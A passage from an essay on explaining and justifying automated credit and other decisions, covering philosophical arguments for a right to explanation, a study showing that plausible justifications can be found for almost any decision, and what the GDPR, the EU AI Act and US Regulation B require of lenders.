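Steps 3 and 4 are therefore much stronger for justifications that appeal only to outcomes. If a hospital wants to treat the sickest patients first, it can check whether it did so without opening the model. Babic and colleagues leave open whether process or outcomes should count for more, because they suspect the answer depends on the setting. But they give a case in which outcomes aren't enough. A hospital treats the sickest patients, notices that most of them are white, and switches to treating the poorest, most of whom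 are black. The patients treated are racially balanced overall, but the hospital still owes people an account of why it changed its rule.

A small injustice can also be hard to detect from outcomes. Suppose the organ procedure that penalizes drivers of red sports cars were an opaque network, and one in 500 of its 10,000 patients drove such a car. If half of all patients normally got an organ, ten of these 20 drivers would get one without the penalty, and about nine with it. Chance alone often makes a larger difference, so nobody would notice. Babic and colleagues use the example to show that understanding a procedure doesn't guarantee trust in it. The example also shows that people may need to understand a procedure to discover they shouldn't trust it.

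One could avoid this by giving the model only acceptable information. The philosopher Robbins objects that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues reply that we may know the considerations but not their weights. For example, a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores, and let a model find the best combination. This is a good reply for tables of data, but it doesn't help with X-rays, because the biased pneumonia model could infer a patient's age from the image even though nobody had listed age as a consideration.

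### Knowing that a model is reliable

The conclusion also requires the model to be reliable, and paracetamol may be a misleading comparison here. Researchers in a drug trial observe both people who take the drug and people who don't, but a lender can observe repayment only among the people it lends to. If it refuses everyone with six accounts, it will never learn how many of them would have repaid, and its records can't show that the rule was a mistake. It could find out by lending to a random few of them, but it would risk losing money.

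The comparison also leaves out who bears the risk. Someone who takes paracetamol accepts a small risk for her own benefit, but our applicant is harmed by a refusal that mainly protects the lender. She can reasonably ask for more than evidence that the model is right on average.

Babic and colleagues' fifth step is still sound, because people often have good reason to trust things they don't understand. But people trust paracetamol because institutions test it, and Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse such trust. Whether our applicant should trust the lender's model depends on whether anyone independent has tested it.

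### Justifying the decisions of a racist model

If justifying a decision doesn't depend on the motives behind it, someone with bad motives can offer a justification that looks good. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, but its real purpose may be to exclude people from poorer and more ethnically diverse areas.

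Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how often such a cover story would be available. They used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom the authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend. They set aside 1,235 people as test cases and used the rest to find justifications, as follows:

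1. A program went through every combination of up to two facts about a person's charge and criminal record, such as a felony charge with two earlier juvenile convictions.
2. It kept the combinations whose members had reoffended significantly more or less often than the whole group.
3. For each test case, it looked for a combination that matched the person and supported the decision, whatever the decision was.

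Each justification was simple, applied to the person, agreed with public records and never mentioned race, age or sex. But the program chose each justification without regard to how the decision was made. Zhou and Joachims tried the program on four ways of labelling people as high or low risk.

| How the system labels people | Decisions with a justification |
|---|---|
| The original COMPAS labels | 91% |
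| By race alone | 88% |
| By whether they actually reoffended | 92% |
| At random | 83% |

A defendant whom the racist system labelled high risk would therefore usually get a reason he could check and find to be true. For 846 of the 1,235 people, the program could have justified either label. This is possible because everyone belongs to many groups. A man's current charge might put him in a group that reoffends more than average, while his small number of earlier convictions puts him in another that reoffends less.

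The program also exploited the fact that some combinations will look significant by chance if enough are tested. As in explanation hacking, the defendant sees only the combination the program selected.

People may not be able to detect a dishonest system by comparing the justifications it gives them. Zhou and Joachims found that these justifications often contradicted one another across many cases, but they found no obvious level of contradiction that would reveal a dishonest system. Honest justifications also contradict one another if they are short enough to read, because they leave things out.

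Babic and colleagues cite this study as an example of research on putting justifications into practice, but the study is really a warning about them. They acknowledge that a justification is worse to the extent that it misleads, but say that even a false one forces the decision maker to make a claim that others can examine. They also oppose automating justifications, but a dishonest official could still pick a convenient statistic by hand.

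Their best answer is that a justification must still hold when the results of the whole system are examined. In their example, a hospital justifies its decisions by saying that it treats the sickest patients, but it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. That justification may hold if the white patients are sicker, but it may not if doctors more often fail to recognise illness in black patients. The racist system in Zhou and Joachims' experiment would fail this test at once, because it sorts people by race. Zhou and Joachims conclude that measures of a whole system may reveal unfairness better than explanations do. They also want auditors to propose and compare their own justifications instead of relying on the decision maker's.

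The same approach works for the company that claims to hire locally. If it rejects someone from a poor street nearby and accepts someone from a rich street farther away, its stated reason doesn't fit its decisions. Anyone with both applicants' files can see this without knowing what the managers were thinking or inspecting the program, but a rejected applicant has only her own file.

### Reasons that the recipient can accept

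Tajouri and colleagues are less willing than Babic and colleagues to let justification replace explanation, because people often want both. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that there are several kinds of rational action, including reaching agreement through open argument. They combine this with the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument has to persuade a particular audience and that no argument is binding in itself.

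One framework distinguishes four ways to explain or justify a decision. In each, the explanation and the justification can differ. For example, an explanation based on norms has to name the ones that guided the system's designers, while a justification may cite any norm the system complies with, even one nobody had in mind. Tajouri and colleagues apply the framework to university admissions in France, where applicants often find the official reasons unconvincing.

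French universities were traditionally open to everyone who had passed the school-leaving examination. Under an earlier national system, oversubscribed courses sometimes chose between equally good applicants by lottery. In 2017, France's highest administrative court found that the lottery had no legal basis, and in 2018 the government replaced the system with Parcoursup, in which each applicant makes ten unranked choices. According to Tajouri and colleagues, Parcoursup uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which matches two groups according to their preferences. Universities set their own criteria, and some rank applicants by hand while others use local algorithms.

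| Kind of justification | What it appeals to | Why it failed to convince rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sound science and engineering | They wanted advice on which courses to choose, not details of the algorithm |
| Norm-oriented | Legal or moral standards | The system follows the law, but they believed that good students had earned a place |
| Expressive | Values that the recipient shares | The authorities valued efficient matching, while they found the process dehumanising |
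| Communicative | An exchange of arguments | They got standard replies and had little chance to respond |

The opacity here comes mainly from how each university ranks applicants, which they can't see, rather than from the Gale–Shapley matching algorithm, which people have understood for decades. The problem may be worse for master's courses, which use a separate platform. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, which reports that one director of a law course admitted to selecting by grades, although the rules forbid it. On the platform, the reason given for a rejection is then that the student had a "satisfactory level" while those admitted were "excellent". One applicant who wanted to become a notary, and had done internships in the profession, felt that nobody had considered them.

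Tajouri and colleagues think a real exchange of arguments is the most promising remedy. They recognise that it would take a lot of work, since a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 requests for reasons in a short time and doesn't have the staff to answer them individually.

Their framework is useful for finding out why a justification doesn't convince people, but less suited to judging whether it is good, because people can accept bad reasons and reject good ones. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had agreed to it, and warn against justifications that merely pacify people. A lender that tried different letters until applicants stopped complaining might do well by Perelman's standard without improving its decisions.

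An exchange of arguments offers some protection against this if the lender has to change its decision when it can't answer an objection. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that people with many accounts often default, and she replies that three of her six accounts are store cards she has never used. The lender has to check whether people with unused cards default more often too. If its records don't distinguish used cards from unused ones, it can't know whether its reason applies to her.

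## What the person affected is owed in morality and law

A lender can ignore a refused applicant's letters unless she has a right to an answer. Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to an explanation and what it would have to contain. European and American law already gives refused borrowers a right to one, but the explanations it requires answer some of our applicant's questions much better than others.

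### A right to speak up for oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C., set out to improve its schools, where only 8% of eighth graders were at grade level in mathematics. It introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

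In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues from cases like this that people have a moral right to explanation. She treats a right as a limit on decision makers' discretion. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that no one could reasonably reject it as too burdensome.

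The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her interests to decision makers and to pursue them within an institution. It has three parts:

- Representation means having a say in the rules. Our applicant might tell the lender that it shouldn't count store cards that people never use.
- Agency means being able to plan around the rules, for instance by closing three accounts before applying again.
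- Accountability means being able to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected, such as an account that she closed years ago but that her file still lists as open.

These abilities matter most in institutions that people can't avoid and in which others have authority over them. Vredenburgh's extreme example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Vredenburgh counts private companies among these institutions if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without, and credit is often such a good.

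### Explaining the rule and its reasons

Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need in order to object to the rule or to its use in their case. A rule-based causal explanation states the rule and what generally causes the result it rewards, which people need in order to plan.

Our lender could give a normative explanation by writing that it takes off a point for each account beyond two because customers with many accounts default more often. For a causal explanation, it might add that borrowers who pay off some of their debts usually become more likely to repay a new loan. This differs from a counterfactual explanation because it describes borrowers rather than the lender's formula. Vredenburgh prefers causal explanations partly because they encourage people to make a real improvement instead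 of just changing a proxy for one.

But our applicant couldn't learn from such general advice how many accounts to close. Vredenburgh allows that people may deserve more personal explanations in a society where credit is important to their lives, and our applicant needs one.

People often need an explanation, as well as evidence of unfairness, to recognise and contest an unfair decision. Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles such cases. Most people have no lawyer in the family and couldn't tell from a test score alone that anything was wrong. Similarly,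 someone who learns that an employer rejected her for a low credit score can't properly challenge the decision until she knows that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which is a doubtful assumption.

Explanations also cost money, and writing one for each person could be too expensive, but a short general one may be useless. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions outline their rules and give people free access to experts who can help apply them, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. When Indiana tried automated welfare decisions, a state senator complained that people who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

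An outline of how a program works can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government program that looked for benefit fraud estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income equally between fortnights. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would calculate her income as $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such errors without knowing how the program had processed their own case.

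Vredenburgh thinks accountability doesn't usually require knowing the motives behind a particular decision. A decision-maker could therefore hide its real motives behind a plausible excuse, since Zhou and Joachims showed that a program can find a respectable statistical reason for almost any decision. The free experts she proposes offer some protection, because someone who advises many rejected people can notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

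If a process is so complicated that even an outline of its rules would be inaccurate, she thinks the stakes determine whether institutions may use it. They may not use it to impose serious harms or withhold entitlements if people can't find out how to meet its requirements. They have more freedom when they distribute benefits, as long as everyone competing for them is equally well placed to understand the criteria. She treats credit as an entitlement, so her view seems to forbid lenders from refusing people credit using a network whose rules nobody can state.

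### Whether explanations make decisions worse

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that this interest in self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation has to be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision makers can't set the right criteria in advance and have to discover them. They find this conflict in human decisions and a similar one in AI systems.

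An editor may recognise a good novel without being able to say beforehand what makes a novel good. If a rule forced her to choose by criteria that anyone could check, such as length and the number of characters, she could explain every rejection, but she would publish worse books. The rule would therefore harm readers and the better writers.

How far this applies to loans is debatable. A lender knows it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it. If Rudin is right that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones on credit files, a lender would usually lose little accuracy by choosing a model it can explain.

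The final decisions can also be more accurate than the model if applicants can use explanations to correct its mistakes. Suppose that an opaque model makes 15 mistakes in 100 applications and an explainable one makes 16. If the explanations enable two applicants to get errors in their files corrected, only 14 mistakes remain. This works only for mistakes that applicants can recognise, and the writers the editor rejected may not be able to correct her judgement this way.

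One could also reply that Vredenburgh asks only for an outline of the rules, so a lender can keep its accurate model. But Cordasco and Véliz could answer that a rough outline of an opaque model isn't reliable. Their objection therefore seems strongest where no simple description is accurate. They accept that people sometimes have a claim to a detailed explanation, but they base it on legality, fairness or trust. For a refused borrower with such a claim, it may not matter much which principle supports it.

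### Judging results instead of reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts Vredenburgh's standard for justifying a right but doubts that a right to explanation can meet it. She thinks people want explanations to check decisions for fairness, protect their autonomy and detect harm to society. Learning which input made a difference is often not enough for this. For example, a bank might refuse someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. The bank may count loan history because it shows whether people use credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth. The applicant needs to know which reason applies before she can judge the refusal.

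Taylor argues that people often can't get such explanations from automated systems. It may be impossible to establish what made the difference to a complex model's decision, and asking a model for its reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Giving explanations would also require companies to reveal far more than anyone expected of bank managers. She therefore proposes judging automated decisions by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act against it, however it works.

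These difficulties seem smaller for a lender than Taylor suggests. A lender can often find out what affected a decision by changing a few entries in the applicant's file and running the model again. And although the model itself has no reasons, the people who chose its inputs usually do. Taylor acknowledges this and points out that companies tend to keep those reasons secret as well. But that secrecy is an argument for a right to explanation, because the law can require companies to disclose them.

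Outcomes can reveal unfairness, as Zhou and Joachims also concluded, but they are much less useful to a person deciding what to do next. Our applicant can't tell from statistics about refusals that closing three accounts would help, and Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve aims such as protecting autonomy.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, also want to move away from transparency, but they still want people to be given reasons. They want an algorithm to help people understand why its decision is correct, and argue that this serves fairness, planning and people's ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. It would help our applicant argue about whether accounts should count. But to plan, she also needs to know the threshold the lender actually uses, even if it is the wrong one.

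### Decisions by people and by machines

One view is that people deserve an explanation because a decision affects their lives, whether or not a machine made it. A loan officer who refuses without giving a reason treats an applicant no better than a program would, and few people care why a navigation program chose one street over another. A program never decides entirely alone, since people choose its data, set its threshold and put it to use, so on this view the duty to explain falls on them.

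Vredenburgh can accept all of this, because her argument applies to any institution that people have to deal with and can't understand, including one without computers, such as the bureaucracy in *The Trial*. The objection therefore counts only against a special duty for machines, not against the general duty.

Automation can still make that duty more urgent. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points out that an automated service leaves people no official to argue with, and that advice about its decisions is less likely to make intuitive sense than advice about a human decision. She also thinks that people who follow the advice make the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. In König and colleagues' simulations, however, people who followed bad advice made the old model less reliable, so the effect probably depends on what the advice changes.

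### Justifying a whole system to the public

Pamuk worries that explaining decisions to individuals can give institutions more power over them. She imagines a child-protection program that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, from being on time for appointments to giving up drinking or moving to a new home. Following this advice gives them some control over the outcome, but they have to take it on authority and have little real choice about following it. She also doubts that publishing technical details would help them much, because it mainly empowers experts from private companies.

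She therefore wants governments to justify each system as a whole to the public. The justification should be understandable to ordinary people, appeal to standards they have settled through politics, and let them hold someone responsible for how the system distributes benefits and burdens.

One of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revokes the visas of people whose posts fit the description. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and didn't explain how it was using the tool. Pamuk asks whether it would be enough to publish the phrases the tool weighs heavily. The list might help a student decide what to delete, but the public still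 wouldn't know how often the tool is wrong or who is accountable for its mistakes.

Pamuk writes about governments, but the loan example shows why her point matters for lenders too. In the district where merged banks had left old accounts listed as open, the lender could truthfully tell each refused person that their file showed too many accounts. Suppose it refuses 30% of applicants there and 10% of equally reliable applicants elsewhere. No explanation of a single refusal contains these figures, but anyone who saw them would want to know what was different about that district.

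This kind of justification can't replace an individual one. A borrower needs a way to correct an error in her own file even if the system works well for most people, and a majority can settle on standards that are unfair to a minority. Pamuk's proposal is more convincing as an addition to a personal right than as a substitute for it.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

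Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The articles don't use the word "explanation", but Recital 71, one of the introductory statements that guide interpretation, does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in favour of such a right.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information that showed very good credit standing. In 2019, an Austrian court found that the firm had not given her a sufficient explanation. The firm told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided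 that the firm had already done enough. CK sued, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to reveal.

The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. This applies even though the agency only supplies the score and another company makes the decision.

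In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to enable them to contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the process doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person should be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

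The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible story about equal weighting isn't enough if the rating was produced in some other way, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the rating that led to the refusal. For our applicant, telling her that she would have got the loan with three accounts would probably meet the standard. But the lender could probably also say that she would have got it with five accounts and a clean record, because the Court didn't require the changes to be ones that a person can make.

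The judgment is harder to apply to a large neural network. A company can usually find out how changing a few inputs would change the output, but there may be nobody who can state the network's principles in plain language. The Court ruled out complexity as an excuse but did not say what a company should do if it has no faithful explanation to give.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it needn't tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a company's secrets, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

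This may also help to check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court feared that a right to information would be useless if companies could give false answers. Its expert thought CK should get the data the firm had processed, the formula, the value assigned to each of her entries, and the ranges within which different entries received the same value. To let her check these, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make this list a general requirement. However, an authority that has the disputed material can notice if the explanation doesn't match it, which a customer usually can't.

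### Decisions in which a person has the last word

The GDPR rights to contest a decision and to learn the logic behind it are weaker if a loan officer really makes the final decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

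Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to lenders, our applicant could use this article to find out whether the officer had simply followed the model's recommendation. Many lenders buy their models and would need the developer's help to answer her. Article 13, which Pamuk also discusses, addresses this by requiring systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. But that information is for the lender, so our applicant would get only what the lender passes on.

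### Adverse action notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons, so a lender can't merely say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic involved.

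Vredenburgh contrasts this with American discrimination law, under which employers have to explain their decisions only when there is evidence of discrimination. She thinks the difference is reasonable because a credit decision usually has higher stakes than one employer's decision about a job application. The credit rule also supports her claim that explanations are not too burdensome to provide, since lenders already have to give reasons for every refusal.

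The lender must give the reasons it actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. Our applicant might receive a notice listing "number of open accounts" and "missed payments". She couldn't tell whether she had too many accounts or too few, and she might open another one, which would lower her score. If the lender named only one principal reason, its choice between the two could depend on which approved applicant it had compared her with, as the test of the Wells Fargo procedure showed.

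### Which questions the law answers

The four rules differ in how well they answer our applicant's three questions.

| Rule | What produced the refusal? | What could she change? | Was the decision justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, in outline | Only if the explanation happens to mention a change she can make | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not by itself | No | She can contest the decision, but the article sets no standard for a good reason |
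| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly, through the main elements and the system's role | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Regulation B | Yes, the principal reasons | She has to work it out from the reasons | No |

The law is therefore weakest on justification. Under Article 22, our applicant could tell a member of staff that three of her accounts are unused store cards, but the article doesn't specify what the lender would have to show in reply. Her right to contest the decision is still valuable because, as Vredenburgh points out, people can't use an explanation of a refusal to overturn it without some process of appeal.

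Discrimination law comes closer to requiring a justification, but it starts from results. Vredenburgh describes how, in American employment law, a troubling statistical pattern can oblige an employer to justify its hiring practice. Under one rule of thumb, there is evidence of discrimination if a protected group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. If an employer hires 20% of white applicants and 12% of black applicants, the ratio is 60%, and the employer has to give reasons for its method. Calculating this ratio doesn't require looking inside a model, but it does require the records of many applicants.
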